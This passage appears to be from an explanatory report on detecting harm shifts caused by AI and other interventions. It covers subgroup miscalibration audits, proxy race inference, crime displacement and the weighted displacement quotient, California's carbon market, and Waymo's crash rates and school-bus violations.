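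*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses one sample to sort people into "pockets" with similar predictors of the outcome, and a separate sample to test the model's average error in each pocket. In 15 of 17 simulations with an error planted in one demographic group, the audit located the error better than the strongest alternative grouping. It did badly when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, so it might miss a car's failure to recognize people in yellow clothing. When observations came from 150 correlated units, such as hospitals, it raised false alarms about average errors in 9.1 percent of runs, against a target of 5 percent.

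Modenesi and colleagues tried the audit on synthetic data based on a real program for selecting patients who need extra care. They converted the program's score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions each patient had. Overall, the prediction averaged 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the 1.36 observed. But in a pocket containing a third of the records, mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, it was too low by 0.78, and in the healthier pockets it was too high.

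They also audited a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. They could not compare Hispanic and white patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in about four hospitals, and they could not test one group of neurological patients because a single hospital supplied more than 20 percent of the stays. An audit is more informative if it lists such groups as untested than if it passes them without saying so.

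High accuracy can also hide a poorly served subgroup. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a model that was 89 percent accurate for men with a high body mass index but detected only 10 percent (plus or minus 10 points) of their positive cases.

These audits look for prediction errors, so a small group they flag may have been served just as badly before the system was introduced. A causal tree instead looks for differences in the system's effect. It repeatedly splits a trial's participants by age, income or other characteristics, choosing the splits that make the estimated effects differ most. A causal forest averages many such trees.

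León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, show how easily such searches mislead. They simulated a treatment that reduced the rate of bad events by about a third for most patients and had no effect in one subgroup. With deliberately permissive settings, two search methods falsely declared that the treatment harmed a subgroup in 66 and 70 percent of the simulated trials, and a third, the causal forest, did so in 98 percent. The methods also overstated the risk ratio in the chosen subgroup by 57 to 63 percent, because a search for the largest apparent harm tends to pick groups that had more bad events by chance, a problem known as the winner's curse. León and Anderson's correction brought the estimates within 10 percent of the true value but did not reduce the number of false declarations.

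To confirm a finding, the evaluator should fix the exact definition of the group in writing, then run a single test on people whose data were not used in the search. The easiest way is to split the existing data into a search half and a test half, but if all of group B took part in the trial, splitting lowers the chance of detecting the rise in B from 52 percent to 29 percent. A new trial or another hospital's records would be better. In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) found that models that split their data this way can need up to 27 percent more data to predict individual effects as well as models that don't. They argue against splitting by default, but they are concerned with accurate prediction, and a claim that a system has harmed a particular group still needs to be tested on data other than the data that suggested it.

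Searching for harmed groups can also protect people while a trial is running. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a treatment that harmed a tenth of participants and had no effect on the rest. A common rule for stopping trials early, applied to all participants together, stopped fewer than 20 percent of the simulated trials, even when the harm was severe. The paper's method estimates each participant's chance of being harmed and gives more weight to those likely to be harmed. On data from a software update tested on 500,000 people, it stopped the trial after 40,000 participants instead of 60,000. It performed poorly in trials with only 200 people.

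### When group membership is unknown

Many organizations do not know who belongs to the groups they need to test. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for only about 6 percent of its American members (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). These members chose to answer, so they may differ from the rest. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups can be invalid when data are selected this way, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about who is missing.

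LinkedIn and many American lenders instead infer race from surnames and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures for the two:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

*STRATA* (2025) reports that its error rate on Florida voter records is 15.1 percent and that it often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighborhoods as white.

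Even a small error rate in inferring group membership can hide a harm shift. Suppose a method classifies 94 percent of the population correctly, but only 7,000 of the 10,000 people it labels as group B belong to B. The risk among the people labeled B rises from 17 to 20 per 1,000, which is half the true increase for B. Detecting that rise takes about 31,700 people in each arm, instead of the 9,800 needed when group membership is known.

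*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that misclassification mixes the groups' true effects, which tends to shrink estimated disparities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports one comparison of small-business loans in which the gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with race inferred from images. But Xin and colleagues also cite mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated disparities. They explain that BISG's errors depend on neighborhood wealth and racial composition, which may also affect the outcome.

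An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking a random sample of people which groups they belong to and following up with those who do not reply. If that is impossible, the evaluator can calculate the range of changes in risk consistent with the data instead of a single figure. Osoba and colleagues use probabilities instead of assigning anyone a race, encrypt the individual data, and delete them after calculating the totals. This protects privacy but does not remove the errors in inferring race.

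### Reports and near-misses as early evidence

Complaints and incident reports can reveal a problem before enough harms accumulate for a trial. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group files more reports than expected from its share of the population. The researchers applied the method to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. One version, which corrected for testing 29 groups, flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by March 23, 2021. The researchers already knew that myocarditis was a real side effect and which groups it affected, so this was easier than monitoring every possible complaint.

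An evaluator can infer harm from reports only if they know something about how likely different groups are to report it. If a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, its risk must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Harm is harder to detect in groups that rarely report it. If group B's members were half as likely as A's to report a given harm, B would file 10 percent of reports under the old practice, the same as its share of the population, even though its risk is twice A's.

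The test also compares groups with each other, so it could flag group B for a disparity that predates the AI system. An evaluator looking for a harm shift should compare the number of reports per member of B before and after deployment, and check whether people's willingness to report has changed.

Near-misses, such as a driverless car illegally passing a stopped school bus, provide more data because they are more common than injuries. If group B had ten near-misses for every harm, and each affected a different person, its near-miss rate would rise from 200 to 260 per 1,000. About 770 people in each arm would be enough to detect that increase. But an AI system can change how often a near-miss leads to an injury, so the evaluator needs evidence that the old ratio still holds before treating a rise in near-misses as a rise in harm.

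## Following harm that moves outside the evaluated system

These tests can find a harm shift only among people whose harms the evaluator counts. The bank whose AI fraud detector protects only its mobile app shows this limit if app users are group A in the invented example, telephone customers are group B, and each harm is a fraud. The app's records show only the drop in fraud against group A. More data about app users would not reveal the 60 frauds added to group B, which are in another department's records, or the frauds committed by any fraudsters who moved to a different bank, which are in that bank's records.

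When police or shopkeepers make a crime harder to commit, offenders may move to another place, or change their targets, timing, methods or type of crime. Criminologists call this displacement and have studied it for decades. But crime sometimes also falls in places that a measure never covered, for example because offenders overestimate its reach. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.

### The weighted displacement quotient

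Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a simple measure of both effects, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses counts of crime from a treated area (*A*), a surrounding buffer where displaced crime would probably go (*B*), and a control area that the measure should not affect (*C*). With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after:

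WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) ÷ (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Dividing by the control area's count removes trends that affect all three areas. The "areas" can also be groups of people. In the invented example, app users are the treated group and telephone customers are the buffer. If a similar bank without a detector had 500 frauds in each period, then

WDQ = (260/500 − 200/500) ÷ (540/500 − 900/500) = 0.12 ÷ (−0.72) = −0.17

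So telephone customers suffered one added fraud for every six that the detector prevented in the app. Provided that crime fell in the treated area, relative to the control area, the values mean:

| WDQ | Crime in the buffer | Total for both areas |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Fell by more than in the treated area | Fell |
| Between 0 and 1 | Fell by less than in the treated area | Fell |
| Between 0 and −1 | Rose by less than it fell in the treated area | Fell |
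| Below −1 | Rose by more than it fell in the treated area | Rose |

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), a guide for police from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, treats a quotient between 0 and −1 as a partial success because the intervention prevented more crime than it displaced. That is reasonable if the goal is less crime overall, but if different people live in the two areas, a quotient in this range indicates a harm shift. The quotient of −0.17 is close to zero because the detector prevented so many frauds in the app, yet group B's risk rose by 30 percent.

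The guide also works through a real project in a deprived neighborhood in Lancashire, England, which combined enforcement with better lighting and youth outreach. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area:

WDQ = (157/318 − 178/308) ÷ (110/318 − 207/308) = 0.26

The guide misprints the answer as 0.411, but either figure indicates diffusion. To express the result in crimes, an evaluator can calculate how many each area would have had if it had followed the control area's trend, then subtract the number it did have:

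treated area: 207 × 318/308 − 110 = 104 crimes prevented
buffer: 178 × 318/308 − 157 = 27 crimes prevented

### Where the quotient misleads

The quotient does not come with a margin of error. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing Redevelopment Sites*, recommends it for its simplicity but stresses that the results are only descriptive. If each crime in the Lancashire counts occurred independently of the others, the estimate of 27 crimes prevented in the buffer would have a standard error of about 24. The data are therefore consistent with no diffusion, and even with about 20 displaced crimes. The fall in the treated area is much too large to be due to chance.

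The quotient's sign can also mislead. If frauds had risen from 900 to 990 in the app and from 200 to 260 by telephone, the quotient would be 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67, which looks like diffusion although both groups are worse off. Bowers and Johnson avoid this by attributing displacement to an intervention only when crime has fallen in the treated area. But a very small fall still makes the quotient unstable. If the detector had prevented only 10 frauds in the app, the 60 added telephone frauds would give a quotient of −6.

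The choice of buffer matters just as much. A rise from 200 frauds to 260 is 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a buffer of telephone customers at many banks, with 2,000 frauds between them, the same 60 added frauds would be less than one standard error. A buffer that is too small can miss the displaced crime. The COPS Office guide suggests trying several sizes, and Cahill used two rings around public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., one out to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The Washington results consistently pointed to diffusion, while those from Milwaukee were mixed.

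An evaluator can also choose a control group that receives some of the displaced harm. Suppose 50 frauds moved to the comparison bank, raising its count from 500 to 550. The evaluator would conclude that fraud was rising by 10 percent everywhere and would expect 990 frauds in the app and 220 by telephone without the detector. The detector would seem to have prevented 450 frauds in the app and added 40 by telephone, for a net reduction of 410. The true net reduction is 360 − 60 − 50 = 250, after subtracting the 60 frauds added by telephone and the 50 added at the comparison bank. The evaluator would overstate the benefit, understate the harm to group B and miss the harm to the comparison bank's customers.

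These problems are worse in studies not designed to detect displacement. In *Measuring immediate spatial displacement*, Weisburd and Green (1995) used a Minneapolis policing experiment to show that the choices that help researchers detect a program's main effect can leave little power to detect displacement.

### How often crime moves

Most studies find less displacement than critics of crime prevention expected. The COPS Office guide cites a review by Guerette and Bowers that covered 102 evaluations, with 574 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. Signs of displacement appeared in 26 percent of the checks and signs of diffusion in 27 percent. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase was usually smaller than the reduction in the treated area. In a British program to regenerate poor neighborhoods, researchers examined 383 buffer zones and found diffusion in 23 percent, displacement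 in 2 percent and neither in the rest.

Research on "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers on a few high-crime streets or buildings, supports the same conclusion. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, and crime was more likely to fall than to rise in nearby areas.

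Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion from a large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. In *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, they studied more intensive policing and city services on selected streets. The direct effects were modest, and crime appeared to move to neighboring streets. The results ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. Property crime moved most easily, while there was suggestive evidence that homicide and rape fell by 5 percent across the city. Blattman and colleagues suggest that when police deter people with a lasting motive, such as money, they look for another target, whereas a deterred crime of passion may never happen.

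These studies are good evidence that displacement is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about harm shifts, because most measured crime in adjacent streets. Only 14 percent of the checks in Guerette and Bowers's review were for a switch to different targets, which is how an offender would move from app users to telephone customers. According to the COPS Office guide, researchers may also undercount displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that victims rarely report.

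### California's carbon market

The same question arises with pollution. California requires large emitters of greenhouse gases to hold a permit, called an allowance, for each tonne they emit. The state reduces the number of allowances over time, but companies can trade them, so a refinery can buy allowances instead of cutting its own emissions. Burning fuel also releases fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which, unlike greenhouse gases, directly harm people living next to the refinery. If this local pollution rises while total greenhouse gas emissions fall, both the kind of harm and its victims may change, which Graham and Wiener would call a risk transformation.

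*Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto et al., 2018) compared regulated facilities' average annual emissions in 2011–2012, before trading began, with those in 2013–2015. Greenhouse gas emissions rose at 52 percent of facilities, and by about 6.8 million tonnes a year in total. Fine-particle emissions rose at 51 percent. California's official greenhouse gas total still fell, mainly because it included imported electricity and companies bought less power from out-of-state coal plants. Companies could also meet part of their obligation with offsets, which are credits for reducing emissions elsewhere. About three quarters of the offsets came from projects outside California, which did not improve the air around the companies' own plants.

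The increases were more common near disadvantaged communities. Where greenhouse gases and fine particles from nearby facilities both rose, 54 percent of neighborhoods were classified as disadvantaged under CalEnviroScreen, compared with 31 percent where greenhouse gases fell. But Cushing and colleagues had no comparison group of unregulated facilities, and California was recovering from a recession, so emissions might have risen even more without the carbon market.

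Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023), in *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?*, estimated the effect of the market itself. According to the Carbon Tax Center, an advocacy group, they used industrial facilities too small to fall under the program as a comparison group. They also modeled how pollution spreads through the air, because the people who breathe it may live far from its source. They estimated that the market lowered emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides at the facilities in their sample, and narrowed the gap in pollution exposure between disadvantaged and other communities.

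| | Cushing and colleagues | Hernandez-Cortes and Meng |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Regulated facilities, including refineries and power plants | Industrial facilities regulated only by the carbon market |
| Period | 2011–2015 | 2012–2017 |
| Comparison | The same facilities before trading | Smaller, exempt facilities |
| Exposure | Living within 2.5 miles | Modeled spread of pollution |
| Main result | Greenhouse gases rose at 52% of facilities | Emissions fell by 3–9% a year, and the exposure gap by 6–10% a year |

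Both results can be correct, because emissions that rose over time could still be lower than they would have been without the market.

The studies also cover different facilities. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* (2023) objects that Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out refineries and power plants, which produced three quarters of the emissions under the program. They excluded these industries because other regulations also affected them. The article argues that these regulations would have lowered emissions, so they cannot explain why emissions rose. It describes two gas-fired power plants and three refineries whose carbon emissions rose, in areas where people of color made up 58 to 88 percent of the population. All five also emitted more of at least one major local pollutant.

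That reply rules out one explanation but does not show that the carbon market caused the increases. Gas plants also run more when demand for electricity grows or a dry year cuts hydropower. I think Hernandez-Cortes and Meng offer better evidence of what the market caused at the facilities they studied, but their result does not necessarily apply to the refineries and power plants they excluded. Cushing and colleagues show where pollution rose for people living near those plants, but do not establish what it would have been without the market.

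If production moved from regulated plants to the smaller exempt plants in the comparison group, emissions there would rise and the program would look more effective than it was, just as the detector looked more effective when fraud moved to the comparison bank. And if the out-of-state coal plants found other buyers for the power California no longer bought, people living near them would gain nothing from the fall in the official total.

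In theory, an emissions market can either widen or narrow the gap in pollution exposure between disadvantaged communities and others. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng explain in a post for UC Santa Barbara that companies that find it expensive to cut emissions will cut less under a market. The gap can widen if disadvantaged communities are downwind of those companies, or narrow if other communities are. Because the gap is an average over many neighborhoods, pollution can still rise in some of them even when the gap narrows.

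### Fraud detectors and content moderation

An AI fraud detector could cause displacement, but we cannot tell from the crime studies how much to expect. Fraudsters want money, and according to the COPS Office guide, offenders with that motive are more likely to look for other targets. Physical distance, which discourages a burglar from trying another district, hardly matters to someone who steals by telephone. But the guide also reports that new identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud without any sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. After banks in New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines, crime there fell and researchers found no displacement to other kinds of robbery.

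Fraud could plausibly move from app users to telephone customers after a bank introduces a detector, and the bank would have to measure whether it does. It could start with a difference-in-differences comparison against a bank that has no detector, covering the amounts lost as well as the number of frauds. The number of frauds could fall while harm rises if the remaining victims lose their savings instead of a small payment that the bank refunds.

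Content moderation could displace harm in a similar way. If an AI system removes abusive messages from one platform, some senders may give up, and others may contact the same people on a platform with weaker moderation. Suppose, in another invented case, that frequently targeted people receive 10 abusive messages a month on the first platform and 2 on the second before the system is introduced, then 6 and 7 afterward. The first platform would report a 40 percent fall in abuse, while the people it meant to protect would receive 13 messages a month instead of 12. Neither platform's records alone would show this increase, but a survey asking the same people about abuse on every service could.

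Abuse might also shift to different people, whom such a survey would miss. The evaluator would then need a separate sample of the second platform's users, including people who never had an account on the first.

### Drawing the boundary

An evaluator can start by asking how the harm could continue once the system blocks its usual route. For each answer, they should list the people who might be affected, then choose a comparison that the system is unlikely to influence. The COPS Office guide offers three criteria for choosing where to look: there should be a logical reason to expect displacement there, the area should be of suitable size, and no other intervention should be affecting it. For the bank's fraud detector, the list might look like this:

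| Where harm could reappear | What to count | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers of the same bank | Frauds and losses per 1,000 customers | Telephone customers of a similar bank in another region |
| Customers of other local banks | Frauds and losses at each bank | Banks in a region that the same fraudsters rarely target |
| App users tricked into sending money themselves | Losses from every kind of fraud | App users of a distant bank without a detector |
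| Any of these people in later years | The same counts every quarter | The same comparison groups, while they have no detector |

Later periods matter because offenders need time to find new targets and learn new methods. According to the COPS Office guide, most evaluations of crime prevention last less than two years. A bank that stopped counting after three months might record the fall in app fraud and miss a slower rise elsewhere. If the comparison banks install detectors in the meantime, the evaluator will need new comparison banks.

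People can also leave the evaluated system. Cahill wanted to know whether crime followed public housing residents to their new homes, but could not obtain their addresses in either city. A bank has the same problem if customers close their accounts after a fraud, because its records will not show their later losses. Where possible, the evaluator should contact a sample of those who left.

No evaluator can follow every route, and displaced harm can go unnoticed in a large population. If customers of other local banks normally suffer 2,000 frauds a year, a rise of up to about 125, twice the number of harms added to group B, could be chance.

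## Automated driving and the people still at risk

Road crashes are easier to track than fraud. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies that run driverless cars to report crashes that injure anyone, whether that person was in the car, in another vehicle or on foot. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes a full count.

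By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's figures to that date, still its latest in late November, show far fewer injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers would have caused. The figures do not separate children from adults, though the clearest sign of a new danger concerns children getting on and off school buses.

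### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's baseline extends the one Scanlon and colleagues built from police-reported crashes. It covers only passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash rate for crashes never reported to police, which a federal estimate puts at 32 percent of all injury crashes. This amounts to dividing the reported rate by 0.68.

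The last step is an adjustment for location. Crash rates are generally higher in the dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by its own mileage there:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles driven in an area × human crash rate in that area)

Suppose human drivers in a city have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 75 percent of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of driving would average 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5. A fleet with a rate of 4 would look worse than human drivers when compared with 2.8 but better when compared with 5.

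Across Waymo's five areas, the benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.67. Waymo had 183 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than the about 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate. It had 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the about 58 expected.

The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so some of the gain could come from Waymo's vehicles being newer. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages.

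### Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

Waymo reports injury crashes separately for three groups of people outside cars. The first two columns of the next table show Waymo's own figures, and the last two show rough recalculations with harsher baselines.

| | Observed | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, ignoring unreported crashes | Expected, at the average rate for whole urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
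| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 63 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 44 | 14 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 29 | 14 |

The reductions relative to Waymo's benchmark are much too large to be due to chance. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the lower bounds of the 95 percent confidence intervals are reductions of 84 percent for pedestrians, 74 percent for cyclists and 63 percent for motorcyclists.

The human crash rates behind the last column come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They cover all police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the urban areas around Waymo's cities, without adjusting for where its taxis drive. Adjusting for location is reasonable because Waymo does much of its driving in places like San Francisco, where cyclists and pedestrians are common, so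 the unadjusted rates are probably too low. Even with these rates as the baseline, none of the three groups is worse off. But if cyclists' risk had stayed the same, nine or fewer crashes would still occur about one time in eight, so the evidence of a benefit to cyclists depends partly on the location adjustment.

Teoh and colleagues also made their own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' crash reports and removed incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

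For cyclists, however, the rate was 19 percent higher, based on three crashes where human drivers would have had about 2.5. That is too few crashes to show a harm shift. If the risk were unchanged, three or more would happen 46 percent of the time, and the confidence interval runs from 62 percent lower to 269 percent higher. The rates for pedestrians and motorcyclists were lower than the human rates, but each was based on a single crash, and those intervals also include no change. Waymo's later data, with more than five times the mileage, make a large rise in cyclists' risk very unlikely.

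All these rates are per mile, so they do not include harm from extra traffic. By Waymo's benchmark, pedestrian injury crashes would rise only if its taxis drove more than about 13 miles (93 ÷ 7) for every human-driven mile they replaced. But a taxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk replaces almost no car miles, so it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians.

### A larger share of fewer crashes

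Front-to-rear crashes, where one vehicle hits the back of another, now make up almost half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars:

| Injury crashes | Expected | Observed | Share of expected | Share of observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 17% | 48% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 39% | 8% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 9% | 4% |
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 100% | 100% |

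Someone who saw only the last two columns might think that Waymo's cars had made rear-end crashes more common. In fact, these crashes fell by 48 percent. Their share rose because the total fell by even more:

change in share = (88 ÷ 169) ÷ (183 ÷ 1,024) = 0.52 ÷ 0.18 = 2.9

So the mix of crashes changed, but the risk of this type of crash did not rise. Similarly, group B's share of harm grew under the hypothetical rival system even though its members became safer.

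Koopman and Widen imagined a robotaxi fleet with twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure is less certain, with an interval from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher.

Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, but researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, covering every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driver crashes, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle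 crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Both results agree with Waymo's, where injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent and single-vehicle injury crashes by 97 percent.

This is a weak check for harm shifts. The proportions of crash types don't show whether any type became more or less frequent, and Jang's categories combine pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Waymo also accounts for 79 percent of the driverless incidents, so the results mostly describe one company.

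Jang also found that a language model classifying crashes from the companies' descriptions missed most of those in which the automated car struck the other vehicle. Separate data on the point of contact showed 26 such crashes, but the model identified only 7, because it tended to follow the companies' wording even when instructed to ignore blame. Anyone who relies on a company's account of who hit whom could miss harm in the same way.

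### What the crash table leaves out

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside its cars, but the table does not show whether the injured person was inside or outside. In each of the 88 front-to-rear crashes, the injured person could have been a passenger in the taxi or someone in the vehicle behind.

Airbag data are partial evidence of who benefits. Waymo's taxis had 0.05 crashes per million miles in which their own airbags opened, compared with 1.06 for the benchmark vehicles. Subtracting these from crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle leaves those in which airbags opened only in someone else's vehicle. That rate was 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for the benchmark. People in other vehicles therefore seem to have gained, though by much less than people in the taxis.

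Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analyzed. An empty car has no occupants to injure but can still injure a pedestrian, so part of the fall in total injuries comes from having fewer occupants and does not benefit people outside the car. In Jang's comparison across all companies, someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human-driven ones, but the driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had a passenger. Jang's estimate is therefore that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap. That gap is in how often a crash causes an injury, so the estimate does not mean that empty cars explain 42 percent of Waymo's fall in injury crashes.

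The table also omits the victims' age, disability and skin color, but an evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on the size of a hidden shift. Only seven injury crashes involved pedestrians, so the number could have risen only for a subgroup of pedestrians that would have had fewer than seven such crashes with human drivers. By Waymo's benchmark, that subgroup would account for less than about 7.5 percent of pedestrian injury crashes with human drivers.

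A small group's risk can still rise within that limit. Suppose wheelchair users would have been the victims in two of the 93 expected crashes but were the victims in four of the seven that occurred. Their crashes would have doubled, but Waymo's table would look the same. The increase from two to four could also be chance, so even a table with a row for wheelchair users would not show whether their risk had risen.

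### Detection of children and people with darker skin

Laboratory tests give a reason to look for such shifts. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians whom a detection program fails to find. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier studies in which programs missed children more often than adults, and darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people. It also tests eight detection methods, five of them designed specifically for pedestrians, and examines how a person's pose and objects blocking the view affect detection.

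They also examine whether the gaps remain among pedestrians who appear the same size in the image. A child looks smaller than an adult at the same distance, so size could explain why a program misses more children. That explanation would help an engineer find the cause, but it would not make children any safer.

A missed detection may not lead to an injury, because a car has many chances to detect the same person as it approaches, and Waymo's cars use laser sensors and radar as well as cameras. Comparing detection rates between groups also leaves out how human drivers perform, and they too may notice some pedestrians later than others.

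Waymo's table does not include age or skin tone, so it can't show whether these gaps appear in crashes. But the gaps would have to be very large to cause a harm shift. Waymo's pedestrian injury rate is 7 ÷ 93, or 7.5 percent, of its benchmark. A group of pedestrians would be worse off than with human drivers only if their risk relative to their own baseline were more than 13 times that of the average pedestrian. With the harshest baseline above, a little over three times would be enough. If the gap were smaller, the group would still be safer than with human drivers but would benefit less than the average pedestrian, which is an unequal gain.

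### The school-bus violations

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars failed to do so. The software included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, some cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, wrongly classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its signals were still active.

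In one such violation that became public, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus on September 22, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, the car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students travel to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would comply, and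 the company refused the district's request.

Waymo had installed a software fix in stages between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but that the district had recorded five more violations in November after being told of the update. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix.

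Violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026 and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry on January 23.

According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on a five-lane street in Austin on the morning of January 12. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the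 car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and none hit anyone.

This failure differed from the one that led to the recall. The car stopped correctly and stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer, so correcting the August software could not have prevented the failure. Two days later, a Waymo was involved in an incident with a bus on a special-needs route. The bus's passengers may be less able to get out of a car's way.

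On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to decide whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the incident total is confidential and that a query is not a defect finding, though it can lead to another recall. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March. NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

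### A hazard without a measured rise in injuries

Critics dispute Waymo's claim that its cars treat school buses better than human drivers do. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that the company's violation rate was perhaps ten times the human rate. Neither side has published enough to settle this. Waymo considered data on human violations before the recall but did not include them in its report, and Koopman does not show his calculation.

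The counts from Austin cannot settle it either. Koopman notes that most reports come from there because its buses carry cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. A higher count in one city may therefore only reflect better recording. The five ordinary cars on January 12 show that human drivers break the same law, but one bus stop is too little evidence to show how often they do. An evaluator would need to know how many times each kind of driver met a stopped bus and how many times they passed it.

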